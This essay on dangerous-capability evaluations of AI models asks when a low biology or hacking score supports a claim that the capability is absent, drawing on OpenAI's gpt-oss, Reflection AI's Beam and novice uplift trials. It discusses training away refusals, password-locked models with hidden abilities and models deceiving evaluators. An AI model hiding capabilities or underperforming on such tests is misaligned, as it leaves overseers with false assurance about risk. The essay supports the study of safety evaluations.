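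## When a claim that the capability is absent is justified

Finding out why a model scored low is only part of the work. To get from the score to the claim that a dangerous capability is absent, a developer needs four premises:

1. The test covers the knowledge or skill that someone would need to cause harm.
2. The model performed as well as it could on the test.
3. Nobody likely to misuse the model could get more out of it than the evaluators did.
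4. Nobody could cheaply supply what the model lacks, through further training, documents or a search tool.

If all four are true, the model would be little help to someone planning an attack. If any is false, the conclusion can be wrong even when the score is accurate.

### Whether the test covers what matters

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They consider a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score highly ambiguous, because question-and-answer tests leave out hands-on skill and laboratory access. Those omissions do little to weaken the case that a low-scoring model lacks the capability, since a model that doesn't know basic virology is unlikely to be much use with the harder parts of the work.

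A low score is more misleading when the test measures something an attacker doesn't need. Ho and Berg give the example of ProtocolQA, in which a model must find errors that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so a model that fails this test might still be useful to them.

The objection is relevant to gpt-oss because OpenAI's retrained version fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues partly answered it with a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Its 52 protocols come from specialists who had used them in their own laboratories, and none is available online, so an attacker could not look up the right version.

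A developer could also defend a narrow test by arguing that it covers a step no attacker can skip. This argument holds only if the attacker can't get help with that step from a colleague, a manual or another model, which is hard to establish.

Whether a score is low also depends on the test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. A model that scored 20% would look weak but nearly match the experts. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, the company's first open-weight model, scored only 37.9% on a test of advanced biology, but PhD-level biologists average less than 14%.

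### Whether the model gave its best

Some failures of elicitation are trivial. Reflection AI noticed that several models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which caused the scoring software to treat their answers as missing. The company corrected this for every model, but an evaluator who hadn't noticed the problem would have mistaken a formatting error for missing knowledge.

It is harder to know whether better methods would have raised the score. After retraining gpt-oss on hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues tried training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose among several next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of several answers didn't help. These results are the best answer to the concern that the evaluators missed something, because a model whose score barely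 changes under several different methods is probably near its limit.

The methods had weaknesses in common, however. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their agent software basic, and that other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and divides up the work. Reflection AI's Beam solved 9 of 14 easy hacking challenges, about half of the medium ones and not the single expert one. The company acknowledges that Beam's agent software was not tuned for cybersecurity and that a stronger version could raise the scores materially, but argues that performance drops too sharply on the hard challenges for this to change its conclusion. The company may well be right, but it did not test Beam with stronger agent software, which would have settled the question.

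### Whether misusers could get more out of the model

Evaluators at a large developer have more skill and money than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools to test gpt-oss, and they note that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. This premise was therefore probably true of gpt-oss for most potential misusers at the time of testing.

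People who want to misuse a model have more time than its testers did, because nobody can recall published weights and people will keep finding better ways to train and use them. A failed attempt to elicit a capability in August 2025 is only weak evidence about what someone could do with the same weights in 2028.

They can also try more often. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Counting repeated attempts also raised Beam's score on an ABC-Bench task about getting DNA orders past screening software. It averaged 27.9%, eleventh of 13 models, but scored 51.6% and came fifth when only the best of three attempts counted.

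Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced group could manage this when searching public code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Repeated attempts also help only people who can recognise a success. People can usually tell when an exploit works, but a novice with ten different laboratory plans has no easy way to tell which is right.

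### Whether the missing knowledge is cheap to supply

The filtering experiments showed that restoring filtered knowledge takes little computing, so this premise depends mostly on how hard it is to find and use the right material.

OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least in the short term, from training gpt-oss on more biology.

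The same result can also be read to mean that removing the data isn't what keeps a capability out of the model, because the removal made no visible difference. The comparison is indirect, since the two models may differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the hazard filter had removed, and they list doing so among the steps that might have raised its scores.

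A model with search tools may be able to look up knowledge it lacks, so a developer who claims that a capability is absent should test the model with the tools that users will have. Wallace and colleagues did this by giving the retrained gpt-oss a web browser.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One success is enough to show that a model has a capability if the evaluator can rule out luck and a memorised answer, but a failure shows only that a particular effort did not succeed.

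It would be a mistake to conclude that failures count for nothing. How much they count depends on how likely the effort was to find the capability if it was there. Call that likelihood d, and let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability. After a failed attempt the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that p, the probability before testing that the model has the capability, is 50%, and that two evaluators both fail to find it and report the same score. If the first made a thorough effort, which would find the capability 90% of the time if it were present, the probability falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If the second made a half-hearted effort, which would find it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%.

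Evaluators can estimate d by making the same effort on models known to have a hidden ability, such as password-locked ones. If they recover the ability in nine models out of ten, 90% is a reasonable starting estimate. It may be too high, because the ability could be hidden or missing in a real model in some way that it was not in the practice models.

### A claim with stated limits

Evidence can support roughly this claim: by a certain date, people with a stated level of skill, using stated data, tools and computing, could not raise this version of the model above a stated level on these tests. It is then reasonable to expect that someone with fewer resources would not do better soon afterwards. No test can support the stronger claim that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon.

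The details that Wallace and colleagues published are enough to write out such a claim for gpt-oss in biology.

| What to state | gpt-oss-120b in biology |
|---|---|
| Version | Near-final model, with refusals trained down to almost 0% |
| People | OpenAI researchers using the company's own training methods |
| Added data | Public biology questions, including WMDP's; OpenAI's internal datasets; artificial errors in laboratory protocols |
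| Tools | Web browser |
| Computing | Meant to match an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars |
| Repetition | Most popular of several answers, with no improvement |
| Result | Below experts at debugging protocols; below OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the company's own tests |
| Not tried | Retraining on the filtered documents; more elaborate agent software |
| Date | August 2025 |

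Officials and executives can still make a firm decision about releasing a model if they choose in advance how capable an attacker they are worried about and what result would stop the release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, defined who counted as a non-expert, what kinds of attack were in scope and what would count as a material improvement.

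Another objection is that these details might help attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline for this reason, and judged that the value of openness outweighed the remaining risk. Security concerns also don't explain every omission, since Ho and Berg found that companies' reports often leave out harmless information, such as whether the elicitation was good enough. They could not tell what Anthropic's risk threshold for Claude Opus 4 meant in one trial, where a fivefold improvement on a baseline of 25% would apparently require a score of 125%.

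### Elicitation in the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary and that developers can show by other means that they comply with the law. The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

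The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's elicitation requirements, which are in Appendix 3.2. Developers who sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their effort must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples of elicitation methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, additional tools and more computation while the model answers.

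These requirements closely match the premises about the model's best performance and the abilities of people who might misuse it. A signatory that tested only the released version of an open-weight model, with its refusals intact, would struggle to show that its testing matched what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model.

As an exception, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets signatories use less advanced methods if these are enough to rule out systemic risk conclusively. This is sensible for a model so weak that no amount of effort would make it dangerous. Using a low score to justify the exception for a more capable model would be circular, because weak elicitation may be the reason for the score.

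The safety chapter also covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. Its later training adds to the total, perhaps by a lot, but smaller open-weight models could easily stay below the threshold.

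### How three developers argue

OpenAI argued partly that the capability was absent. Its internal safety advisers concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In biology, much of the case depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's separate tests. If OpenAI rated o3 too low, its rating of gpt-oss is probably too low as well.

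OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most biology tests some existing open-weight model already scored about as well. This argument doesn't require the capability to be absent. Its main danger, as Wallace and colleagues point out, is that a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a high level. If ten models in a row each score three points higher than the last, the total rise is 30 points, although no single developer added much.

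Reflection AI relies almost entirely on the argument that Beam adds little risk. It rates Beam "Limited" for biological and chemical weapons, meaning the model does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam doesn't lack the relevant knowledge. It scored 61% on a test about human pathogens, narrowly the best of 13 models and about twice SecureBio's reference score for human experts.

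The report's wording is less careful in chemistry, where Reflection AI describes Beam's 62.4% on WMDP as showing "limited" capability. After correction for guessing, Beam's score is about 70% of that of GLM-5.3, the best model in the comparison. Refusals can't explain the difference between the two scores, because the company compared the probabilities of the answer letters.

Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, more than all but one of the other models. Reflection AI reports no test of a version with the refusals trained away. That omission would seriously weaken a claim that Beam lacks the capability, but it matters less here because an attacker can already download models with similar scores and weaker refusals.

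Reflection AI's trial with novices adds very little. Twenty people without a science background, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, but did no laboratory work. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but 17 of the 20 scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, Kimi's average falls to about 1.1. The company concludes that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support this, because no group worked without a model and some of the zeros with Beam may have been due to refusals.

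When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it based its safety argument on safeguards. Anthropic says in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, so it added stricter protections, including external filters, as a precaution. This argument is more cautious than claiming that the capability is absent, but a developer that publishes its model's weights can't use it.

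### From knowledge to harm

The remaining uncertainty is how much a knowledgeable model helps someone in practice. Anthropic tested this by giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed wrote much better plans, with far fewer critical failures, than those who had only the internet. An earlier experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between plans written with and without a model, but it used models from 2023, so a finding of no effect can apparently go out of date within two years.

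Gupta and colleagues ran a larger planning study that covered all four kinds of weapon. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Some plans written with its help contained expert-quality instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality instructions do not prove that the model provided extra help, since people may find much of the same information online. The model may still have provided extra help with the other three kinds of weapon, even though the study did not confirm it.

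The best evidence from a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

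Of the 77 participants with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) with only the internet. The models had done better than experts on written biology tests, so their high scores overstated how much they would help a beginner. Participants struggled most visibly with a task that required correct DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

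Safeguards are unlikely to explain the result. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so no external filters were blocking answers. Refusal training might still have led the models to decline a few questions, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory work. Hong and colleagues attribute the participants' difficulties to inaccurate answers and trouble getting better ones.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate.

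Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

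This is mildly reassuring for a claim that the capability is absent. If models that knew a great deal gave novices only modest help, a model that truly lacks the knowledge should give them less. Members of the internet group could search the scientific literature and online textbooks for eight weeks, and 71 of the 76 still did not finish, which also suggests that documents are a poor substitute for skill. But a trained biologist would get much more out of the same documents, and probably out of the same models.

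The trial also gives OpenAI's case for gpt-oss some indirect support, because participants could use o3 and OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices. The support is slight because participants could switch freely between o3 and other models, and the trial could easily have missed a real effect.
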